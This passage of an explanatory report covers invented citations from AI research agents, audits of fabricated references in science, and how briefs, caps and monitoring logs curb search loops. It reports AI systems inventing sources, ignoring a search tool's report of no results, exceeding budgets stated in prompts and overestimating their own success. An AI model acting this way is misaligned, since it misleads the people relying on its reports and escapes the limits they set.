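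Comparing Google's own products gives better evidence. The share of cited addresses with no trace was 4.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search and 13.3% for it as a research agent, so something about the agent probably raised the rate. Readers also have more bad citations to deal with when a report cites more addresses. Google's agent cited about 113 per report, of which about 15 would have had no trace, compared with one or two of the roughly 41 that OpenAI's agent cited.

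### Citing only the pages an agent has visited

Some systems can't invent an address. WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that Rao and colleagues describe, collected its references from pages it had opened. A harness can similarly store the address of every retrieved page and have the model write only a number, which the software replaces with the stored address.

Companies rarely explain whether their systems copy addresses in this way or let the model write them, but dead links can help show which. Search results include some pages that have since disappeared, so a system that copies addresses from them should cite some dead links. A system that makes addresses up should produce mostly dead links with no archived copy.

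By this measure, OpenAI's deep research agent seems to have copied most of its addresses, since 65% of its dead links were stale. The figure was about 60% for the two Claude models and 28% for Google's agent. It was zero for the four GPT models with ordinary search, which had only about 110 dead links between them. Rao and colleagues, who could not inspect the systems, take the zero as a sign that these four models were not getting their addresses from search results.

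Search tools can themselves supply dead links. In a second set of tests, Rao and colleagues put questions from 32 fields to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. They collected 168,021 addresses from the records of the search tools, not from the text of the answers, and 8.2% were dead. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. An agent that copied every address correctly would still pass on dead links at similar rates.

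### What the archive test gets wrong

The archive test can overcount invented addresses because the archive is incomplete. If a real page disappears without having been archived, the test can count its address as invented. The archive's coverage also varies by language and type of site, so the overcount could be larger for some systems than for others if they cite different parts of the web.

The test can also miss invented addresses. Some websites block all automated visits, and Rao and colleagues did not count those blocks as dead links. They later opened 383 such addresses in a real browser. About 16% showed the page and 84% showed a paywall or another block, and the researchers classed both groups as not dead. But a block shows only that the website is running, so an invented address on a publisher's site could produce the same block and not be counted. An invented address can also redirect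 to a site's home page and appear to work, or match an archived copy of an error page and be counted as stale.

It is safer to assume that the rates Rao and colleagues report could be too high or too low. They describe the rates as conservative lower bounds, but real pages that were never archived push the rates up. The gap between the two research agents is probably too large for unarchived pages to explain. About three quarters of the untraceable addresses from Google's agent would have to be real pages for its rate to fall to that of OpenAI's agent.

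### Newer models

The makers of all ten systems in the table have since replaced the models behind them. Newer models have been tested in different ways, so their results can't be used to update the table. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) found that GPT-5.5's references were more often verifiable when the model reasoned for longer. The very low rates in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* are also encouraging, but those models already had the records they needed.

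Newer models do not always invent fewer citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on the same 92 requests for legal documents. Early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document and included less famous ones, while GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases. A lawyer checking a document from a newer model may therefore have more citations to look up and recognise fewer of them at a glance.

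## How often do non-existent sources get past the people who should catch them?

Non-existent sources make up well under 1% of references in most large collections of scientific papers, but their share has risen steeply since 2024. When a journal accepts a preprint that contains non-existent sources, about 85% of them remain in the published version. Estimates of the total vary widely between audits, and no audit can show which tool produced an error.

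### An estimate of 146,932 in one year

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. Three of its four collections, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, host preprints, which authors post before any peer review. The fourth was a random 10% of recent papers in the medical archive PubMed Central, excluding preprints.

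The researchers looked up each title in two large academic databases, allowing for small differences in spelling, and matched 95.1% of references. They then used GPT-4o-mini to set aside news articles and other non-academic documents and to repair garbled titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the rest. When it listed a work only because other papers cited it, they counted the work as real if at least three papers cited it.

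Some unmatched references are real works that the databases lack, and these existed long before chatbots. Zhao and colleagues therefore took November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, as a baseline and counted only the excess over it. In simplified form:

εₜ = *u*ₜ − *u*₀

*N*ₜ = *R*ₜ · εₜ

where *u*ₜ is the share of references unmatched in month *t*, *u*₀ is the share in the baseline month, *R*ₜ is the number of references and *N*ₜ is the estimated number of invented ones. The full calculation also allows for changes in which journals people cite.

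Suppose 0.3% of references were unmatched in the baseline month and 0.7% in a later month with 800,000 references. The excess is 0.4 percentage points, or 3,200 invented references. An unmatched reference from that later month has a chance of 0.4/0.7, or about 57%, of being invented, so the method gives a total without identifying which references were invented.

| Collection | Excess unmatched references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
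|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The PubMed Central count must have been scaled up from the sample, because 0.27% of the sample's references for a typical month would be fewer than 1,000. The data ended in August, so the annual figure of 146,932 includes a projection for the remaining months, which the researchers made by fitting an exponential curve to the monthly counts.

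Anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022 could also inflate the excess. *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* describes a check in which students searched the web for 100 unmatched references from each of the four collections. The share they judged non-existent agreed with the estimate for every collection. Zhao and colleagues think the true number is probably higher, because they counted only invented titles.

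### What moderators and journals remove

arXiv's moderators turn away some of the affected papers. Among the 30,981 rejected submissions that Zhao and colleagues examined, the rate of invented references had reached 2.2% by August 2025, far above the rate in accepted papers. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of invented references passed moderation. This is a weak test of human vigilance, because moderators don't routinely check reference lists and may not look at a submission at all.

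The researchers traced the published journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. An estimated 85.3% of the invented references were still there. This figure covers only preprints that a journal accepted, so it leaves out any that editors rejected because of their references.

Some editors do reject papers over fake references. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month because of them. Grounded AI, which sells citation-checking software and so has an interest in the subject, told them that it flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work. That figure fits with the 85.3% if journals reject many bad papers but seldom correct the ones they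 accept.

Leading AI conferences have also let invented references through. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) matched titles in 17,842 computational linguistics papers against a database and checked by hand those that didn't match. According to Naddaf and Quill, the share of papers with at least one suspect citation rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025. Goldman (2026) reported in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI text and bad citations, found more than 100 invented citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS.

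### The *Lancet* and PNAS audits

A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University tried to identify individual fabricated references in 2.5 million biomedical papers published from January 2023 to February 2026. beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* (2026) quotes the team's letter to *The Lancet* at length. The team could check only the 97.1 million references (77% of the total) that had a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one record in the main index of medical research.

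Software compared each cited title with the title on record under that number. Claude 3.5 Haiku screened out mismatches that were only differences in formatting, and the team searched four databases for the remaining titles. They counted a reference as an error if its title turned up under another number, and as fabricated if it turned up nowhere. The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

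Topaz's team later applied a similar method to 500,000 papers in the physical sciences, engineering and computing, using the digital object identifiers (DOIs) that publishers assign to articles. The software flagged 1,135 of the 21.6 million references, in 619 papers, according to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026). The results appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS).

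| Period | Biomedical papers affected | Science and engineering papers affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 1 in 650 |
| Early 2026 | 1 in 277 | 1 in 435 |

The share of affected biomedical papers rose about tenfold. News reports often mention a twelvefold rise, but that is the increase in fabricated references per 10,000 papers.

Both audits flagged some real references as fabricated. Three reviewers checked 500 entries from the biomedical audit and estimated that 91% of the references it flagged were fabricated. In the PNAS audit, two experts confirmed that 85.8% of a random sample of 400 flagged references were fabricated. If that sample is typical, about 970 of the 1,135 flagged references are fabricated.

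Missed references are probably a much bigger problem. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone as Topaz's team found there in more than three years. Topaz's figures for late 2025 work out to about 0.013% of the references checked, roughly a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' estimated rate. A non-existent paper has no PubMed number of its own, so Topaz's method could catch it only if a person or program had attached one. The team did not measure how many fabrications it missed.

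A smaller study supports the higher estimates. *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI sampled more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. Naddaf and Quill report that journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found at least one apparently non-existent source in 65 of them. That is about 1.6% of the sample, or 1 in 62, and the publications they didn't check may contain more. The *Lancet* audit is therefore better evidence of how fast the problem is growing than of its size.

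### Tracing an error to a tool

Topaz's team names three possible causes of fabricated references: careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct, and paper mills, which are businesses that sell manuscripts. A reference list doesn't show which of these produced it. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes one pattern that looks like a paper mill, in which the same two authors appeared on 11 papers in one surgical journal with 15 fabricated references on unrelated fashionable subjects.

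Zhao and colleagues have the best evidence that AI is a major cause of invented references, which were more common in arXiv subfields where more of the writing looked AI-assisted (*r* = 0.44). This correlation doesn't show whether the references came from a chatbot answering from memory, a research agent, or a program that formats bibliographies.

The timing is also inconclusive. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz's team attributes the delay to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a paper, but that can't explain the same delay on preprint servers, which post papers within days. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research agents may have contributed, but Google and OpenAI launched their deep research products in December 2024 and February 2025, too late to have started the rise.

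In July 2026, PNAS retracted a commentary on the ageing brain nine months after publishing it. Its authors said they had given Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed numbers to turn into formatted references. Copilot only had to look up the sources it was given, but most of the dozen or so references it produced could not be found in public databases, according to ifeng.com's *谁的锅？因为虚假引用，他们的文章被知名期刊撤了* (2026). The authors had not checked them.

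### Why invented references look credible

Naddaf and Quill examine a made-up article on single-session mental health treatment. The person named as first author has published on that subject, and the two named co-authors have written with her. The journal exists, the volume number is right for the year, and the DOI starts like the journal's other DOIs but doesn't lead to anything. A reader who knows the field would recognise almost every part of the citation.

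Zhao and colleagues found that invented references tend to use well-known names. When the cited authors matched real people, those people had published 68.8% more papers than authors cited in comparable genuine references. But invented references were also less likely to include an author the researchers could identify, so an unfamiliar name can be a useful warning.

In the *Lancet* audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers (91%) had only one or two fabricated references. If two of a paper's 50 references are fabricated, a reviewer who looks up five at random will miss both about 81% of the time. Heavily affected papers are rarer, but 27 of them accounted for more than a third of the fabrications in the PNAS audit. One urology paper in the *Lancet* audit had 18 fabricated references among the 30 checked, all fitted to its narrow surgical topic.

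Few reviewers look up even five references, and they tolerate small discrepancies because ordinary mistakes are common. CIDRAP quotes the *Lancet* letter's estimate that about a quarter of references in medical journals contain some error. Topaz himself missed a fake citation that an AI tool inserted while he was using it to polish a paper, according to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*. The citation passed several rounds of review before an editor noticed it.

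The people best placed to notice a fabricated reference are often the researchers listed as its authors. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, received a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited him. Naddaf and Quill report that the title resembled one of his preprints, but the reference listed *Nature* as the journal and had the wrong DOI. A co-author of the dental paper said that ChatGPT had suggested references and the team had checked them all, but that this one had slipped in during drafting.

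Invented sources can also start to look real in the databases people use to check them. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' bibliographies, and Zhao and colleagues identified a growing number of entries with no real publication behind them. This is why they set a threshold of three citing papers.

### Bad citations outside journals

In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero flagged the report in an automated search for reports with bad citations, then had an expert examine the references. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that 5 of the 45 citations accurately identified real sources, 28 altered the title or other details of a real source, and 12 were too vague to trace.

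GPTZero calls 40 of the 45 titles fake, but most of the titles loosely paraphrase real web pages, so 40 is not a count of non-existent sources. The larger problem was citations that didn't support the report's claims. Of the 33 that GPTZero could match to a likely source, 12 supported the claims, 7 partly supported them and 14 did not. For example, KPMG claimed that a Japanese railway used AI agents to predict disruption, but cited a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI.

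According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, the *Financial Times* verified the errors in KPMG's report, and organisations named in it, including the bank UBS and Transport for London, disputed its claims about them. GPTZero suspects an AI research tool tried too hard to find examples of AI agents. If so, this case would be the closest to a research agent's typical output, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the system and the extent of its use as unconfirmed.

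A World Bank paper on obesity trends had at least 14 fake references, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Courts receive them too. Zhao and colleagues cite an April 2026 *New York Times* report in which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell said that AI hallucinations had caused errors in a court filing. They expect higher error rates in legal and government documents than in science, which has better indexes and more layers of review. They did not measure this, and the opposing side in a lawsuit has a reason to look up every case cited.

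### Bans, retractions and corrections

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit papers with clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as invented references. After the ban, their papers must pass peer review before they can post them, as jmersh explains in *Trust, but Clone the Repo*.

Publishers' penalties vary more. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions with hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may let authors revise if the errors don't affect the conclusions. Johnston bars authors from resubmitting the paper to her journal. ICLR, another AI conference, had GPTZero screen more than 700,000 citations in its 2026 submissions. The software flagged citations in about 1,000 manuscripts for people to check, and the organisers rejected the manuscripts with confirmed fabrications. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* (2026)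 reports that a researcher in South Korea received a three-year ban on journal publications after errors were found in 17 of a paper's roughly 40 references.

Publishers have seldom acted on non-existent sources in papers already in print. When Topaz's team finished its biomedical audit, publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 Peer-Reviewed Medical Papers Have Fake Citations*. Many may not have known about the errors, since the audit had only just found them. In the PNAS audit, publishers had retracted 2 of the 619 papers.

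Editors and researchers also disagree about how to respond. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argued in *The Lancet* for retracting any paper with a hallucinated reference, partly to make other authors more careful. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction is fairer when one or two fabricated references are incidental to the findings, and that many of these are probably honest mistakes. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, would also base the decision on how much the results depend on the citation. That matters most for review articles, because their findings rest on the papers they cite. In the *Lancet* audit, the fabrication rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers.

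It is too early to tell whether the penalties work. The data in all three audits end before arXiv announced its ban.

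## What can a user set before a run to prevent both failures?

A user can prevent some search loops and invented sources by writing a brief that defines when the work is finished and allows the agent to report that it found nothing. A limit in the brief influences the agent but doesn't bind it, so firm limits have to come from the harness, which developers usually control. Most of these settings can also make the agent stop too early if they are too tight.

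### Writing the brief

In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent has to give each sub-agent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Vaguer instructions had led to gaps and duplicated searches. A user handing a question to an agent is in much the same position as the lead agent, so the same list is a reasonable start. Take this weak brief about the invented lighthouse:

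> Write a thorough report on the Skerrin Point lighthouse, with at least 20 sources.

A stronger version would be:

> Find out when the lighthouse at Skerrin Point changed from oil to electric light, and who paid for the change. Leave out later repairs. Rely on the harbour board's records or newspapers of the time, and use tourism pages only as leads. You have finished when each answer has one such source. If sources disagree, give both versions. Cite only pages you have opened, and quote the sentence that supports each claim. If you have tried three different kinds of source without finding an answer, write "not found" and list where you looked. Use at most 10 searches and page openings in total.

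| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| Two questions replace "a thorough report" | An agent can tell when it has answered a question, but it can always make a report more thorough. |
| The brief excludes later repairs | This keeps the agent off a side topic. A range of dates would be riskier, because the user doesn't know the date and might exclude it. |
| It names acceptable sources | The tourism page had the wrong year. |
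| It defines "finished" | One good source per answer ends the search, and a disagreement goes into the report instead of starting another round. |
| It drops the minimum of 20 sources | A fixed number may encourage the agent to invent references. |
| It asks for opened pages and quotations | The user can search the cited page for the quoted sentence. |
| It allows "not found" | The agent has an acceptable way to end a failed search, and the user can see how widely it looked. |
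| It sets a limit of 10 | The question should need only a few steps. |

These instructions can backfire. If the brief accepted only the harbour board's records and they weren't online, the agent might search in vain or give up, so the brief also allows newspapers. Advice on source quality can still be useful. Anthropic's testers noticed that early agents preferred pages written to rank highly in search engines over academic papers and personal blogs, and adding such advice to the prompts helped.

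One good source is enough to confirm a date, but not to identify the best or latest of something. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents in online shops that steered them towards particular products. In the hard version, all 50 of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs stopped on page 1 of 88. The agent bought a product that met the requirements, but the best one was further down. A brief that asks for the best evidence should therefore say how widely to search, such as by naming the databases to use.

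### Permission to report "not found"

Telling a model that it may decline to answer usually makes it decline more often, but it also gives slightly fewer correct answers. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* tested such an instruction on six models. On average, they correctly declined 60.2% of unanswerable questions, up from 50.2%, while their accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. They also used about a quarter fewer tokens per correct response. Qwen3-235B improved on both kinds of question, but Llama 3.3 70B lost 5.5 points of accuracy.

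Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested newer models on questions that no search could answer. For each of 557 questions, they hid every indexed Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. In one condition, the prompt told the agent to answer "unknown" if it had no supporting evidence. In another, the prompt stayed the same, but the search tool reported that it had found nothing reliable instead of returning irrelevant passages. The table gives the share of questions on which each agent said "unknown" or an equivalent, averaged over two question sets.

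| Model | No change | Instruction in the prompt | Search tool reports a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 99.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 largely ignored the tool's report and answered from memory. The instruction worked better on them, but they still said "unknown" at most about a fifth of the time. With Opus 5.5, the instruction reduced correct answers from memory by 16 percentage points and wrong answers by only 4. A user who wants a cited report may still prefer "unknown" to a correct answer with no source. The instruction also raised Opus 5.5's average from 2.8 searches per question to 4.6, so a user who lets an agent report failure also needs to limit how much it searches.

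Only a developer can change the search tool, and a real tool would have to estimate whether a search had failed. The most sensitive detector that Chandradevan and colleagues tried also rejected the results for about a third of the answerable questions. Models that act on these false alarms would leave those questions unanswered.

The wording of the permission matters too. A different instruction, "You may answer from your own knowledge," made one model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment stop too early. It also encourages unsourced claims, which an agent may later attach to an invented reference.

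### How much effort to ask for

Anthropic found that its agents were poor at judging how much work a question needed, so it wrote rules into their prompts. It published the rules in June 2025.

| Type of question | Agents | Tool calls | What the rule helps prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | 1 | 3–10 | Dozens of sub-agents working on an easy question |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 | 10–15 each | One agent spending most of its effort on one side of the comparison |
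| Complex research | More than 10, with clearly divided responsibilities | No figure given | Duplicated searches and gaps between sub-agents |

Anthropic said it wanted to stop its system from putting too much effort into simple questions. The other two reasons are inferences, based partly on the failures Anthropic describes.

The main risk of a low search limit is that a question looks simple but isn't. On the hard questions that Liu and Zhu studied, even a limit of 20 searches would have lost some correct answers. A user who isn't sure how hard a question is could start with a low limit, ask the agent to list what remains unanswered, and then decide whether to do a second run.

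### Limits the agent only reads about

An agent may exceed a limit set in its prompt. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, with a search tool and a calculator. The models often exceeded budgets stated in the prompt and failed to track budgets that were only implied. Wu and colleagues concluded that something outside the model has to enforce the limit.

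A stated limit can improve how an agent uses its steps, especially if the harness keeps a running count. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp with a short message after every tool result that gave the number of searches and page openings used and remaining.

| Limit for each tool | Running count | Correct answers | Cost per question |
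|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 5.2¢ |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 8.0¢ |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 9.9¢ |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 6.8¢ |

With the count and a limit of 10 calls per tool, the agent did about as well as it had with a limit of 100 and no count, and it cost about a third less. At a limit of 100, adding the count raised accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%. Much of the benefit came from keeping the agent from stopping too early. Without the count, it often stopped with most of its budget unused because it judged that it had enough or was stuck.

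The same message could make a loop longer, because it included an instruction to make the best use of the remaining resources. Zhang and colleagues' small models, for example, treated a stated budget as a deadline. The brief should therefore describe the number as a maximum and state separately what counts as finished.

Asking an agent to warn the user when it is unlikely to succeed is less reliable. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' runs and asked the same models at each turn to estimate how much more budget they would need or declare the task impossible. All five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, underestimated the budget needed more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after the run had used 60% of its budget. Stopping a run as soon as the model called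 it impossible saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. But on the search task, three of the five never correctly identified a failing run.

### Caps on steps, money and time

A cap enforced by the harness can stop useful searches as well as loops. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) tested the effect of a tight cap by making Search-R1 answer 200 questions after a fixed number of searches. Search-R1 got 18.5% right with no search, 34% with one, 43% with two, 46% with three and 47% with four, compared with 46.5% when it chose the number itself. A cap of one search would therefore have lost about a quarter of its correct answers, and a cap of three almost none.

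Research agents need a higher cap, but users can choose it the same way, by setting it a little above the length of most successful runs. Liu and colleagues found that 43% of Gemini 2.5 Flash runs reached a limit of 30 searches, while only 2.6% reached a limit of 100. Accuracy was 9.0% with the lower limit and 10.0% with the higher one, so most runs that needed more than 30 searches probably would have failed anyway. A cap that few runs reach can still limit the worst loops. In *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026), an agent that searches stored records had a cap of 20 rounds, and at most 4.7% of queries in any test reached it.

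The harness also needs a rule for what happens when the agent reaches the cap. *W&D* (2026) describes a research agent that makes several tool calls at once. At the cap, the harness prompts the agent to answer from everything it has gathered, so the run doesn't end without an answer. The prompt should also allow "not found", since an agent forced to answer may guess.

A spending cap has to take effect before each call. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, from 21 open-source projects. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. Many existing tools add up the cost after a call, when the user already owes the money. A safer harness estimates the most the next call could cost and blocks the call if that amount exceeds the remaining budget.

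Sub-agents that share a budget can overspend even with this check. If $1 remains and four sub-agents all check the balance before any of them makes a 40-cent call, each sees enough money and together they spend $1.60. In Khan's test, agents overspent in all 30 runs with an unprotected shared counter and in none of the 30 runs with a counter that only one agent could use at a time.

With this safeguard, the harness may refuse calls the user could afford. Khan's default estimates set aside four to six times the actual cost, so a tight cap could end a run with most of the money unspent. Estimates are also less dependable for reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual limit on output doesn't cover.

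Time limits are even cruder. They help a user who needs an answer by a certain hour, but slow websites use up the time just as loops do, so an agent with a short limit may fail because pages took too long to load.

### Blocking repeated queries

A harness can easily block a query identical to an earlier one and return the old results. The main drawback is that this would also prevent retries after a temporary fault, so the block should exempt searches that returned an error.

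Near-duplicate queries are harder to filter, because a loose filter would miss paraphrases and a strict one would block the rewording that finds the right page. The tianpan.co blog post *Deep Research Agents* argues that similar queries are a useful sign that a search on a narrow topic is exhausted, but a poor sign in open-ended research, where the agent should be moving into neighbouring subjects.

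The controller in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* mainly checks whether searches still find new documents, and treats similar queries only as supporting evidence of a loop. After prompting the agent to change its approach, it waits several rounds to see whether that helps. Waiting is slower than blocking and allows some wasted searches, but it is less likely to cut off a search that is about to succeed.

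### Checking coverage before the agent finishes

A coverage check lists the parts of the question and tests whether the agent has evidence for each one before it finishes. Liu and colleagues built one into a larger system that also planned its searches. When the agent proposed an answer, the system marked each condition in the question as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify. It then accepted the answer, continued or tried another approach. Removing this check lowered accuracy on BrowseComp from 18.7% to 15.4%, and removing the planning lowered it to 17.0%. On another set, whose shorter questions gave the system less to check, removing the check lowered accuracy by only one point.

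The check works best outside the agent's control. *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* cautions that an agent's judgment that it has enough evidence doesn't guarantee that the evidence is complete. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), which describes agents that test and score possible solutions, reports that the agent still stopped after one shallow pass when a paragraph was added to its prompt to broaden the search. An external program then prevented agents from finishing early and made them do more work, though in one run the original answer didn't change.

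If every part must have an answer before the agent can finish, one unanswerable part will cause a search loop. The check should therefore count a part as complete if the agent reports "not found, after trying these sources". If the list of parts omits some of the question, the agent can pass the check with an incomplete answer.

### Citing only opened pages

A user can instruct the agent to cite only pages it has opened, but the agent can ignore this. Having the agent cite sources by number makes the rule enforceable. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), the search tool labels each document with two numbers, so "2-1" is the first result of the second search, and the prompt asks for citations from the returned documents. A harness could number only the pages the agent has opened and reject any citation without a valid number.

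A rule that the agent may cite only pages it has opened would exclude real sources it couldn't open, such as books and paywalled articles, and an opened page could still mention a source that doesn't exist. If every sentence must have a citation, the agent may cite the most closely related page it opened instead of inventing a source, even if that page doesn't support the claim. The harness should therefore let the agent mark a claim as unsourced.

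### Which controls users have

Anyone using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can write a better brief, including permission to report "not found" and a suggested limit. Enforced controls are mostly for developers. OpenAI lets developers cap tool calls, while Google itself sets the 60-minute limit on its agent. Running counts, query blocks, external coverage checks and citation filters require access to the harness, so only developers and people who run their own agents can use them.

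A user without that access can ask for some of the same behaviour in the prompt, for example a list of the question's parts, each marked "answered" or "not found". Splitting a large question into several smaller runs also helps, because the user can read each result before starting the next run.

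## How can a user notice a loop while the agent is working, and when should they interrupt?

A loop is easiest to recognise when the agent runs several similar searches in a row and finds nothing new. The user can usually start with a question or a hint, and stop the run only if the agent carries on as before. But loops are easy to miss. Progress summaries leave out most of what an agent does, and in studies of coding and web agents, people overlooked errors even when they had the full trace.

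### Signs of a loop

Five signs can appear in a trace or a detailed progress display, and each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What it looks like | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping queries | New queries ask for the same thing in other words | A rewording may reach a page that the first query missed |
| No new pages | The results are pages the agent has already seen | The agent may be checking a detail before it answers |
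| Repeated fetches | The agent opens a page it has already read | The text may have dropped out of the context window |
| Drift | The queries would not answer the question even if they succeeded | A side topic may lead to a useful source |
| Doubt without change | The agent calls the results useless, then searches the same way again | The search tool may have had a temporary fault |

Any one of these signs is weak evidence, but two or three together over several searches are a good reason to look more closely. Stated doubts deserve particular attention because, in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, agents recognised a broken tool's results as useless almost every time but usually kept searching anyway. The researchers had to ask for those judgments, so they may not appear in an ordinary trace.

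A loop can also involve many different pages. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that keep retrieving and summarising a cluster of papers that cite one another. An agent could open several papers this way without finding any independent evidence. Drift can be just as hard to see. In another of the paper's examples, an agent studying the theoretical limits of reasoning in language models ends up on benchmarks for prompt writing, through steps that each look reasonable.

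### Eight searches and the point to step in

Suppose an agent is trying to find out who paid for the electric light at Skerrin Point. Each search returns five results, but none of them is the harbour board's annual report.

| Search | Query | New results | Page opened | Agent's comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skerrin Point lighthouse electric light | 5 | Tourism page | The harbour board ran the light |
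| 2 | Skerrin harbour board lighthouse conversion cost | 4 | History of the board | The board published yearly accounts |
| 3 | Skerrin Point electric light funding | 2 | None | Nothing on who paid |
| 4 | Who paid for Skerrin Point electric light | 0 | Tourism page | Not useful; try other wording |
| 5 | Skerrin Point lighthouse electricity funded by | 0 | None | Same results as before |
| 6 | Skerrin Point electrification paid for by | 0 | Tourism page | Still nothing on funding |
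| | **The user should step in here** | | | |
| 7 | Skerrin Point lighthouse keepers | 3 | List of keepers | Background may help |
| 8 | Skerrin Point electric light funding source | 0 | None | Not useful; search again |

Searches 3 and 4 were fair attempts. By search 6, the agent had run three searches in a row that returned nothing new, opened the tourism page three times, and abandoned its best lead, the board's yearly accounts. The user could write: "The harbour board published yearly accounts. Look for the ones from 1933 to 1936, or for local newspapers from those years."

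Search 7 returned three new pages, but a list of keepers is unlikely to show who paid for the light. A program that counts consecutive searches without new pages would still reset its count to zero, as if the agent had made progress.

Stepping in after three such searches is a rule of thumb that nobody has tested. Several failures in a row are normal on hard questions. In Liu and Zhu's tests, more than three quarters of searches turned up no new evidence, so a user who interrupted after every three failures would interrupt almost every run. The agent's four attempts at the same approach are a stronger reason to step in here. Zhang and colleagues' harness forced an answer after five useless results in a row, which here would be after search 7. A user can give a hint earlier than that because the agent can keep searching afterwards.

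### A search audit log

Wang and colleagues propose that the harness keep a search audit log, which measures how varied an agent's queries and sources are and how heavily its evidence favours its current answer. If the variety falls too low or the evidence becomes too one-sided, the agent has to use new vocabulary, look for contrary evidence and consider parallels in other fields.

They suggest measuring variety by entropy over the most recent steps:

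*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

For sources, *p*ᵢ can be the share of page openings that went to source *i*. In the first six searches above, the agent opened a page four times, and three of those times it opened the tourism page. The entropy is −(0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25), or about 0.81. Opening four different sources would give 2, and opening the same source every time would give 0.

Queries are harder to score. The first six are all worded differently, so comparing only their wording would give the highest possible entropy for six queries, about 2.58. Grouping them by meaning, with one general query and five about who paid, would give only 0.65. The log's usefulness therefore depends on how well the program identifies similar queries.

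Low variety can also be a good sign. An agent reading ten years of accounts on the harbour board's website would score 0 if the log counted new websites, even though every page was new. Wang and colleagues also suggest flagging queries that differ too much from the original question. If the question was about electric light, that could flag "Skerrin harbour board accounts 1935", which is the best query the agent could send.

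The paper argues for applying cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, to agents, but it reports no experiments and sets no values for the thresholds. Wang and colleagues consider such monitors the improvement that needs the fewest resources and adds the most value. They write that research agents do not detect when their queries have become repetitive. The controller in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* already does something similar by tracking whether searches find new documents.

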